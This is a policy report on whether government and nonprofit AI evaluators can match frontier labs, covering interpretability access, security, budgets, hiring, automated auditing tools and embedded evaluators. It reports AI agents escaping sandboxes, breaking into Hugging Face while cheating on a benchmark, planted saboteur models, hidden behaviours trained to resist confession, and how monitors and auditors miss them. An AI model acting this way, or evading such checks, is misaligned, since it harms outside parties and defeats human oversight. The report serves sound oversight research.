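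But the labs' tools are far from finished. Jack Lindsey wrote in December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team was turning to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months, and did not yet consider its text-based tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An outside evaluator who borrowed Anthropic's best tools would therefore get results that Anthropic doesn't fully trust. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction by another research team, partly inspired by Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

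Outside evaluators can use the simple tools. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers began mapping combinations of neurons to concepts in 2023, and different teams later got different maps of the same model. For practical jobs such as lie detection, these maps generally worked no better than simpler methods. A small evaluation team can build a linear probe in far less time than mapping a whole model would take.

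Open-weight models let outsiders develop more ambitious methods without a lab's permission. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and estimated that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. Goodfire's Nick Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi called the work important but some of the reaction overblown. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* says the field is still very far from fully understanding these models. Even so, the work shows that an organisation outside the frontier labs can do advanced interpretability research.

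What outsiders learn from open models only partly carries over to closed ones. They can reuse the method for building a probe, but d is specific to one model, because another model's activations have different meanings. Evaluators therefore need access to each new model's activations to rebuild the probe. A simple probe might take hours. A tool that translates activations into text probably needs much more training and computing, and could easily use up a one-week evaluation window. Open-weight models are also some months behind closed ones, so the newest forms of test awareness may not yet appear in them.

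Access can help even without special tools. The o3 experiment required editing text, which any competent evaluation team could do. For steering, the lab could supply the direction and let the evaluator choose when to apply it. The evaluator would depend on the lab's choice of direction, but could partly check it by telling the model it was in a test and seeing whether the lab's readings rose. So it makes sense to give outsiders deeper access now, starting with editable reasoning, rather than wait until they can match the labs' interpretability teams.

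### The labs' security objections

Labs worry that deeper access could expose valuable secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied these risks for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier labs, and identified seven kinds of risk. An evaluator, or someone who hacked one, might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. The other three risks are accidental leaks, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation ends.

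Google supported the study, which covers only closed models and leaves out government regulators, but its conclusions don't simply favour the labs. Hurel and colleagues argue that these risks are poorly mapped and have no common standards, so developers restrict access and evaluators don't get the information they need.

The risk of theft depends on what the lab shares. Evaluators can study activations while the weights stay on the lab's computers, but unlimited access to activations could let someone work out the weights. A linear layer computes y = Wx, so anyone who recorded enough different pairs of input x and output y could solve for the weights, W. A layer with 10,000 inputs would take about 10,000 suitably varied pairs, which one long transcript could supply.

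A lab can reduce this risk by sharing activations from only a few points in the network, or only the probe's scores. The evaluator might lose little from these limits. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on small models, activations from one hidden layer gave lie detectors most of the benefit. Whether this holds for evaluation awareness in frontier models is unknown.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because a rival could train its own model on enough raw chains of thought. Limiting how many requests evaluators can make and what they may keep would help, but it would also restrict the testing.

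Labs can also reasonably question evaluators' own security. In July, UK AISI's test environment failed to stop Mythos 5 from acting against real people. No real-world harm resulted, and AISI (2026) reports extensive work since then on sandboxing, monitoring and evaluation security. The failure shows that even a well-funded government evaluator can get security wrong, although containing a model is different from protecting a lab's secrets. Labs have had security failures too, including one the same summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

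Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the lab, the evaluator or both. The controls follow standard computer security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Apollo suggests that the most sensitive work could be done in protected, isolated evaluation environments, but leaves the technical details to future research.

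In one possible design, the evaluator's code runs beside the model on secure machines, and only results that pass a check can leave. This would keep the weights and most activations off the evaluator's own computers. But if the lab ran the secure machines, it could see the evaluator's private tests and hold back awkward findings along with real secrets. A host independent of both sides would reduce that problem, if the lab agreed to put its model on someone else's machines.

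## Do governments and nonprofits have enough people and money?

Better access helps only evaluators who have the staff to use it. CAISI has too few people and too little money for the work lawmakers want it to do. UK AISI has roughly six to eight times CAISI's budget, while METR has raised plenty of money but can't find enough researchers to hire. A bigger problem for CAISI than money in 2026 was that the Trump administration removed its director, stopped it from publishing, and made the most important decisions about new models largely without it.

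### Budgets

UK AISI began inside Britain's science department, DSIT. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, to maintain its current operations. That meant a 9% cut and then a flat budget, while models kept needing longer tests. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year. The £240 million mentioned in Mint's *AI oversight* appears to be the total of the four years at £60 million, not a separate grant.

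CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. CAISI gets half of the loan this year and half in another year, so Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million.

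The loan explains most of the disagreement over how far CAISI is behind. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer gave UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the official figures can produce either ratio:

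| UK AISI budget | CAISI funding | UK AISI ÷ CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million (2026/27), or $80.5 million | $10 million, without the loan | 8.1 |
| £66 million (2025/26), or $88.6 million | $10 million, without the loan | 8.9 |
| £60 million (2026/27), or $80.5 million | $15 million, with half the loan | 5.4 |
| £66 million (2025/26), or $88.6 million | $15 million, with half the loan | 5.9 |

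Associated Press' figure fits the first row and Transformer's fits the last. The lower ratio better reflects what CAISI can spend this year, but the loan will run out, so the higher ratio better reflects what it can rely on. Neither ratio includes Britain's extra £120 million. If UK AISI gets £100 million a year and CAISI stays at $10 million, the ratio will be about 13.

METR depends on donations. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it was still seeking funding for all of its main work. By September 2026 it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That is seven times CAISI's yearly appropriation, although METR may spend it over several years.

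All of these sums are tiny beside what a frontier lab spends. The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package* puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would spend CAISI's $15 million in about 11 hours and UK AISI's £66 million in less than three days. But a lab, unlike an evaluator, has to train its models and run them for customers, so a fairer comparison would be with Anthropic's spending on testing, which the total doesn't separate out.

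The labs' gifts also illustrate the difference in scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. That is more than three times UK AISI's planned budget for the year, although the credits probably cost the labs less than their face value.

### Staff and computing

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. By Transformer's count, it has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The difference in output is less clear. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models when DSIT (2026) published its annual report in July, while CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. These counts don't show how thorough the tests were, and several evaluations can cover the same model, but CAISI has done a lot of work for its size.

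The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is larger, with more than 140 staff in 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which cites the Commission's answer to a member of the European Parliament. Only about 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, but most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office also has well over 100 responsibilities, including enforcing rules that have little to do with dangerous abilities.

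The EU AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models in August 2026. The two units responsible had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other looks at how risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control are managed in the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027, for a total of around 111. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If these two units are the right ones to count, the office would still be about 49 people short of that recommendation after the new hires.

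The office may also struggle to fill those posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160. A later figure was only "more than 140". Departures could explain some of the gap, and both figures are rounded, but the office seems to have missed its target.

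METR had about 35 employees when Business Insider wrote about it, according to Business Standard. It now lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. UK AISI helps fund METR, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical help with assessing whether people could lose control of AI. So when British or European authorities need more expertise, they rely partly on the same few dozen people who already evaluate models for METR. Adding up the staff of all these organisations would overstate the supply of independent expertise.

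Computing is one area where UK AISI is well provided for. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, including Britain's AI Research Resource and exascale supercomputing programme, though it doesn't own these machines or have exclusive use of them. They are useful for studying open-weight models and developing new methods, but much less useful for testing unreleased closed models, which normally run on the lab's own computers.

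CAISI could get more computing power if Congress moved it to the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Some lawmakers have discussed the move, but Transformer does not expect it to happen soon.

### Why it is hard to hire evaluators

A good evaluator needs many of the same skills as a lab researcher, and people with those skills can usually earn more at a lab than in government. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that this made recruitment especially hard for testing and evaluation.

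METR has tried to solve the problem by paying more. Its March 2026 job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026), offered between $285,548 and $503,116 a year. An earlier advert, from around the time Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, offered about $158,000 to $276,000, so both ends of the range have risen by roughly 80%. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, but a nonprofit can't offer shares, and shares in a fast-growing lab can be worth more than the salary.

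METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had raised substantial funding, and that the shortage was of talent rather than money. This is one employer's account of its own hiring, and METR may set an unusually high bar. But if an organisation that can pay $500,000 struggles to hire, one that pays government salaries will probably struggle more.

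CAISI could not pay many people METR's salaries. Its whole $10 million appropriation would cover 35 researchers at the bottom of METR's salary range or 19 at the top, leaving nothing for benefits, managers or tokens. The tokens for a 25-billion-token evaluation cost less than half of one METR researcher's salary, so salaries would exhaust CAISI's budget long before routine tests would.

Experts are also leaving universities and government for the labs. In the newsletter where Hashim reported the GPT-5.6 delay, Celia Ford reported that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had recently left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin also went to Google DeepMind, and the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball went to OpenAI. Median pay for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics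 ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

These people would not have done technical tests such as breaking into simulated networks, so their moves are little direct evidence about the supply of technical evaluators. The moves do show that pay isn't the only reason to join an AI company. Ball argued that decisions made inside the companies, out of public view, will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. Someone who wants to understand frontier models also has good reason to work at the companies that build them. Giving outside evaluators better access to the models might therefore help their organisations recruit, because the work would be more interesting.

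Ford also worried that outsiders who hope to join a lab later may become less willing to criticise one. A government evaluator on a short posting could have the same problem. Kratsios wants people to come for "tours of duty", which would let CAISI borrow lab-level skills for a year or two without offering a career. But many of those people would presumably go back to the companies they had been testing. Rules on conflicts of interest could help, though they would also make the posting less attractive.

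Some people do move the other way, from labs to governments and nonprofits. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's model alignment work, is head of AI safety at CAISI. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Money can't have been the main reason for most of these moves, so governments can recruit some excellent people without matching lab pay, though it is much less certain that they can recruit hundreds this way.

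### The sums before Congress

Kratsios testified to the House science committee the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. When Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked him about CAISI, Kratsios said it "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte had sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The committee had advanced the bill unanimously in June.

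That would double CAISI's appropriation, but it would add only $5 million to what CAISI has this year with the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do work similar to what it does now, but "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. That would be ten times its current appropriation and about a quarter more than UK AISI's planned budget, not counting Britain's extra £120 million.

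Obernolte proposed an amendment for the full $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reported. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported it. Transformer gives another reason for the smaller figure, a procedural rule that kept the bill from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would also authorise $100 million and create a licensing scheme for private auditors, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

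Even if a bill passed, it would only authorise the money, and Congress would have to appropriate it separately. CAISI was still getting $10 million a year when the Associated Press wrote about it in November.

Obernolte's bill would also put CAISI's duties into law, a less noticed change that may matter more than the extra money. Those duties include testing models under voluntary agreements and coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. Because no law currently sets them out, an administration can take them away or ignore them fairly easily. The bill would make that harder and might help with recruitment, since a researcher could be more confident that the job would still exist in two years.

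### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April 2026, Collin Burns became director of CAISI. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher who knew how frontier models work, the kind of director CAISI's supporters had wanted. The White House forced Burns out four days later. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, took over and resigned three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting director while keeping that job.

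In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI continued testing models and advising other agencies.

Governments can have good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted security to count for more in evaluations. But a government can withhold dangerous details and still publish its general conclusions, as UK AISI does. The halt was also supposed to last only while officials put the order into effect, but CAISI had not resumed publishing by November.

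CAISI also had little say in the year's biggest decisions. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials had briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations apparently mattered little. When the government delayed GPT-5.6 later that month, Hashim wrote that the decision reportedly came from the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios. Nobody in the federal government or at the labs was legally required to listen to CAISI in either case, and its lack of influence was not due to a lack of money.

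OpenAI was among those asking the government to strengthen CAISI, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised CAISI's ability to do sophisticated tests. Labs have a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, because they have worked with it for years and security officials might be quicker to delay a release. Their support is still some evidence that CAISI's staff were competent, and some evidence against the claim that the administration sidelined it because its tests were poor.

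By autumn, the White House wanted closer control of CAISI, which had been renamed CAISSI. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

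People who follow CAISSI disagree about whether this is good for it. Some think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding, which is plausible given how little influence it had inside the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down its findings to please the industry. CAISSI has no permanent director, no public reports and no duties set out in law, so it would struggle to resist such interference and outsiders could easily miss it.

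### Why UK AISI has done better

UK AISI has repeatedly found problems in models that labs had already tested themselves. The clearest published cases are the universal jailbreak it found for GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during UK AISI's tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI.

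That last comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the labs decide what goes into a system card, and CAISI may have shared findings that the government didn't want published. CAISI also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software during its week with Claude Opus 4.6. Still, UK AISI has a public record of finding things that labs missed, and it has no more legal power over the labs than CAISI does.

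More money is part of the explanation. UK AISI also knows roughly how much money it will have until 2030, so it can hire people for projects that take years and spend five months building a single test network. CAISI has received the same $10 million three years running while its work has grown, and the loan is temporary.

UK AISI set out to recruit like a start-up inside the government. Experienced lab researchers lead its technical work, which probably helps attract others. But CAISI also has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so a few excellent people can't fully explain the difference between the two.

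UK AISI and CAISI differ most in how their governments treat them. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform regulators' work. In Washington, a national security memo published in June named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. The administration was bringing security officials into AI testing while bypassing CAISI, its own testing body.

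An interim director and closeness to the head of government evidently don't by themselves stop an institute from doing its work. UK AISI has had an interim director since September 2025, and in July 2026 a minister announced that it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. But the institute has continued to publish, including findings that embarrass the labs and, in the case of Mythos 5, the institute itself. That makes it easier for outsiders to tell whether ministers are interfering.

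Even a skilled evaluator like Britain's UK AISI can guarantee little when companies are free to release their models anyway. The MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament, in a debate carried by Westminster Brief, that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Her criticism is partly unfair, because the institute concentrates on other dangers and can't block a release.

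UK AISI's budget also can't guarantee its access to models. Most of the frontier labs whose models it tests are American, and the US government can cut off that access at short notice, as it did in September.

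## Can AI tools let small evaluation teams keep up?

AI tools already let a small team run and read far more tests than it could by hand. They are less reliable at interpreting the results. In the most realistic trial so far, an automated auditor working alone caught one of three sabotaging models, while a person working with it caught all three. Whether such tools narrow the gap with the labs depends largely on which models outside evaluators can use and how soon they get them.

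The hopeful argument is that if AI does the testing, a team that can't hire fast enough can still test more, because each new model makes the team more productive. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* made a version of this argument about the company's own audits in 2025, saying that people working without AI might fall behind because there were more models to audit and more to check in each one. Outside evaluators have the same problem and fewer staff.

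### How an automated audit works

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open tool that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as sabotaging a long task. One AI agent works out what form it might take, and another writes detailed scenarios that could bring it out. A third plays the user and makes up the responses of any software the model tries to use, so nobody has to build a working system. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that score 7 or more. The researcher reads some sample transcripts and adjusts the instructions before running hundreds of scenarios.

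Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents a companion tool for finding problems that nobody has defined yet. Here the researcher supplies the scenario, such as one where an AI financial adviser finds a file showing that its owners will reprogram it tomorrow to push risky investments. If the model refuses to cooperate, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. Researchers then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

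The time savings can be large. Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building a test that it later recreated with Petri in about 15 minutes. In Petri's first trial, five auditor models ran 111 scenarios on each of 14 models, producing 7,770 transcripts. A person who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need about 32 working weeks to read them. UK AISI used an early version of Petri on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it had access to for less than a week.

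Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so people had to supply the ideas. That may be changing, since METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline good enough at designing evaluations. AI-written tests can also be recognizable as tests. The simulated users in Anthropic's Petri wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real people did in a large collection of chats. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and several changes to make the tests more realistic.

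### How often automated auditors find planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so researchers test auditors on models with faults they have planted. Anthropic's 2025 auditing agents had mixed results. One looked for the secret goal of a model trained to have one. It succeeded 13% of the time alone, partly because it fixated on its early ideas, and 42% of the time when Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings. A second agent wrote tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of its runs the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to find them among many suspicious transcripts.

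Bloom distinguished models with a planted quirk from ordinary ones for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. Scores from Bloom's best AI judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, though on only 40 transcripts. So AI is fairly good at measuring a fault once someone has named it, but finding an unnamed one is harder.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best extra tool,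 which had another model write varied texts for the target model to continue, this rose to 58%. By comparison, three of four human teams found the secret goal in the puzzle that Anthropic's agent usually failed, although they worked under different conditions.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. The average success rate across all the tools was 51% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. An outside evaluator with a new model can't know which figure is closer to the rate the tools would achieve on it.

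Repeating an audit helps with some faults much more than others. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of finding a fault, five runs would find it 89% of the time. But the chat-only auditor's success rate varied. It found one behaviour, a concern for animals that made models withhold information, in 60 of 64 runs. On one model, it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, five runs would find the bias 28% of the time. Five runs would also produce 50 guesses for someone to check, most of them probably wrong.

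These were small, older models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a real pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, such as by deleting data, and ran a lighter form of the company's usual audit on these and two harmless versions. Samuel Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. The audit had produced about 2,100 transcripts, too many to spend even four seconds on each. Bowman read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly.

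On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one saboteur. It usually scored individual transcripts correctly, including one in which a model wrote in its reasoning that its actual goal was to sabotage Anthropic. But the averages and the overall summary obscured this evidence, because even the harmless versions misbehaved fairly often. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is only 0.04 higher than if they had all scored 2.

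Treutlein and colleagues point out that the automated auditor would have caught all three if the harmless versions had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. But the saboteurs had no training in hiding their behaviour or recognising tests, and a capable model that did both would be much harder to catch. The saboteurs also did most of their damage on tasks like Anthropic's internal work, and outside evaluators who don't know what that work looks like would struggle to imitate it.

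### Using AI to read transcripts

Evaluators also use AI to review tests they have already run. CAISI had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for staff to read every transcript for signs of cheating, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). CAISI gives three AI reviewers the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known tricks. Each reviewer rates its confidence that the model cheated from 1 to 10 and identifies the relevant messages. CAISI reported the cases with an average rating of 5 or more.

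UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open tool that can search thousands of transcripts for one thing at a time, such as refusals or signs that a model recognises a test. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends reading some transcripts before designing a search, then checking a sample of the results against human judgement. CAISI contributed to the underlying paper, as CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes, so small teams don't each have to work out the method alone. In October 2026 UK AISI released Transect, which helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to examine closely.

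In July 2026, UK AISI still left the final judgement to people. It manually reviewed transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating had not inflated the scores. This is sensible, but manual review will get harder as single runs grow towards a billion tokens.

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. If they averaged 5 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read them all. OpenAI eventually let the team process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read everything once in about 16 minutes at that average length. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

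The AI agents' analysis was often poor, however. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Together, the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

### When the auditor comes from the company under review

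The investigators' AI agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed one.

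Petri's first trial produced slight evidence of a similar bias. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but it mostly agreed with those judges about other companies' models. Anthropic had used judge models from several companies partly to reduce such bias.

Using several AI models as judges helps only if they miss different faults. If three judges each miss 20% of faults independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of faults, compared with 20% if they all miss the same ones. Models from different labs train on much of the same internet text, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

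Confidentiality can also restrict which AI model investigators use as an auditor. OpenAI would be unlikely to let them send its models' raw reasoning to Anthropic's servers. Investigators could instead run an open-weight model on secure machines, but it would be less capable than the best closed models.

Whichever model evaluators use, people have to check what it flags, and that can take up most of the time saved. Suppose an evaluator generates 20,000 transcripts, ten of which show a serious fault. An AI reviewer finds nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, leaving staff with about 409 transcripts to read. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 100 hours, or most of a week for three people, and many evaluation windows are no longer than that.

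### Do the tools help labs more?

Labs can use the same tools, often with better models. Petri and Bloom came from researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, although Meridian Labs now maintains Petri, according to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*. Anthropic's lighter audit of the saboteurs in January 2026 used about 700 scenarios, while Petri's public collection had started with 111 and Anthropic added 70 that month. Outsiders can write more scenarios, but that takes some of the staff time the tool is supposed to save.

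A lab's staff may also use a new model for months before outsiders can. If the length of task that the best models can do keeps doubling at a steady rate, the cost of that delay is easy to estimate:

outsiders' task length ÷ lab's task length = 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

At METR's doubling times of 89 to 131 days, a three-month delay would limit the outsiders' best model to tasks about half to three-fifths as long as those the lab's best model could do. A six-month delay would reduce that to between a quarter and two-fifths. This part of the gap would not widen if the delay stayed constant and progress continued at a steady rate, but it would if labs kept their best models private for longer or if progress sped up.

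The delay matters most to a government that wants to match the labs' capacity, and less to an evaluator who only checks particular claims. METR could work out roughly what 1,200 agents had done on a secret message board without being as productive as OpenAI. AI help can therefore make outsiders much more useful even if it helps the labs more.

The investigation also depended on unusually good terms. OpenAI raised the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and turned off the filters that had at first interfered with the team's analysis of hacking. METR used about $400,000 in free credits. That is more than three times the highest cost estimate for a 25-billion-token evaluation, and 4% of CAISI's yearly appropriation. An evaluator that had a normal rate limit, worked with the filters on and paid for its own usage would fall further behind a lab running an unreleased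 model on its own computers.

Outside evaluators should therefore get early access to a lab's newest model for their own work as well as for testing. But that model is often the one under review. An evaluator could use it to write code and build test environments, where mistakes are easier to spot, and have another company's model or an open-weight one judge the transcripts. The lab could also supply a few versions with planted faults, as Anthropic did for Bowman, so the evaluator could measure how often its tools miss something before relying on them.

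## Does placing evaluators inside the labs close the gap?

Evaluators who work inside a lab can learn far more about its models, and sooner, than evaluators who get a nearly finished model for a week. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab with access close to an employee's. By December only METR's six-person team at Anthropic clearly had such access. Embedding has narrowed the gap in information and time for a handful of organisations, but it hasn't given them many more staff, and no lab has to act on their findings.

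### Why a check before release comes late

Most outside evaluations have taken place just before a release, which makes sense if a model becomes dangerous when the public gets it. The incidents of summer 2026 showed that this can be too late, because an evaluator waiting for the next release could not have prevented them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark that OpenAI was running internally. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's Claude models escaped onto the open internet from test environments that were meant to be sealed, then got into the systems of outside organisations.

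Labs also use some of their best models internally before the public hears of them. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, points out that a week after GPT-6 Astra impressed its new users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally on mathematics problems. Leicht wants outsiders to oversee the company rather than each model, because many of the worst risks come from decisions that staff make long before there is a product to test, such as how to set up a training run.

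Some problems also develop gradually during training. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists a July 2026 study finding that the reinforcement learning used on real products makes models more inclined to do whatever they think their grader rewards. Apollo and OpenAI compared versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, and the later versions sided more with the grader. An evaluator with only the finished model couldn't have made that comparison.

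Apollo has therefore called for outsiders to assess training runs. Its current work at OpenAI shows what this involves. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will check:

- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer's intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
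- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

A pre-release test mostly covers the claim about evaluations and red teaming. To assess the other claims, Apollo needs training data, checkpoints, records of when staff intervened in training, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

The claim about internal use also depends heavily on the claim about detection. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model has tried to subvert its developer five times. If monitors catch 90% of attempts, the chance that they missed all five is one in 100,000, so a clean record would be good evidence against such attempts. If they catch only 10%, the chance is 59%, and a clean record would be very weak evidence.

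### METR's pilot with four companies

METR had already tried assessing companies rather than single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

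Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and the results of a red-teaming exercise that someone at Anthropic had initiated separately.

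METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on the industry. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to comments, but they had no right to approve the final text. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

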